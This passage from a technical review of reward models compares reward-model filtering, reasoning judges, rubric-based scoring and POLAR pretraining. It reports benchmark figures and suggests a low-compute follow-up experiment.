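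Another concern is that filtering with reward models could reinforce their shared biases. To address this, Liu and colleagues had people check samples from the second stage. People agreed with 86 per cent of the labels that the filter kept and 92 per cent of those it reversed. When the older Skywork reward models were the filter, people agreed with about 71 and 60 per cent respectively.

Reward models may not need labelled pairs at all. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on feedback that users give in real conversations, and reports that they outperform conventional models with 70 billion parameters. The comparison uses preference benchmarks, so it does not show how the reward models affect the policies trained with them.

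### Reasoning before scoring

A reward model that writes out its reasoning can check a calculation or a program before it judges the answer. In the comparison that Liu and colleagues published in 2025, reasoning judges beat older conventional reward models on some tests but not the new Skywork ones:

| Reward model | Reasons first | Right answer chosen in the Berkeley test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
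|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | no | 63.0 | 72.1 | 64.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | no | 64.4 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| J1-Llama-70B | yes | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | not reported | 83.9 | not reported |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | no | 83.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |

The models also differ in size and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from general reasoning models used as judges. On JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest setting. It was right on every coding question, while the Skywork model scored 78.6 on them, but judging by the percentages there were probably only 42 such questions. The Skywork model did better on knowledge questions, where reasoning cannot supply a missing fact.

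Reasoning also requires more computation at every step of training, and the gains from adding more soon diminish. When J1-Llama-70B judged each pair 32 times and took the majority verdict, its score on the Berkeley test rose only from 72.9 to 73.7.

There are more serious doubts about whether reasoning helps a judge when a policy is optimised against it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the policy that peaked at 803 and then declined was trained with a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. A judge of the same size, trained to give only its verdict, produced a policy that peaked at 961. Before the judges were trained, the reasoning judge produced the better policy. Reasoning may therefore help most when a language model has had no training as a judge. All the judges and policies had 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

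*GRAM-R²* (2025) argues that reward models should be taught to reason. It criticises POLAR and similar methods for training on a large scale without doing this, which leaves much of the underlying language model's ability unused. Its method uses the model's predictions to label unlabelled data, then trains on those labels, which also reduces the need for annotators. The description of POLAR is fair, since POLAR returns only a number. But given the results with the 4B judges, a reasoning version would not necessarily train better policies.

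### References and rubrics

A reference answer or a written rubric supplies part of the standard for scoring, so the reward model has to learn less of it from training data. The strongest evidence for reference answers is still Dou and colleagues' own PPO experiment with POLAR.

The RewardBench 2 results include two versions of LMUnit, a judge that scores answers against written criteria. The better one, with 72 billion parameters, averaged 82.1, two points behind the 8B Skywork model. It did better than Skywork at spotting factual errors (87.2 to 84.6) and at treating equally good answers alike (90.1 to 81.2), but much worse at checking precise instructions (54.4 to 66.3). This is surprising because LMUnit was designed to apply explicit criteria. A program can check many such instructions without error, and Intern-S1's developers used programs for this.

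Someone has to supply the reference or rubric for every prompt, and the reward is only as good as what they supply. Wang and colleagues think fixed rules can reward mathematics and code, comparison with a reference can improve the reward wherever a reference exists, and learned reward models remain indispensable for matters of taste. A single reference is also least adequate for matters of taste, because many different answers can be equally good.

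A reference also does not keep the reward model reliable as the policy changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* warns that a discriminator fitted only to the starting policy may keep rewarding features that no longer distinguish the policy's answers from human demonstrations. Pretraining on many policies could make POLAR less dependent on any one of them, but Dou and colleagues did not compare their fixed reward model with one updated during PPO.

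No 2026 paper appears to test POLAR independently or build on it. Razin and colleagues' work suggests a first test that would need little compute. A researcher could fine-tune two reward models on the same labels, one with POLAR's pretraining and one without, and use both to score several answers per prompt from a policy outside POLAR's pretraining pool. After putting the scores on a common scale, the researcher could compare the models' reward variance and accuracy on those answers. If pretraining increased the variance without reducing accuracy, that would help explain why it improved PPO but left the 7B model's benchmark accuracy unchanged.
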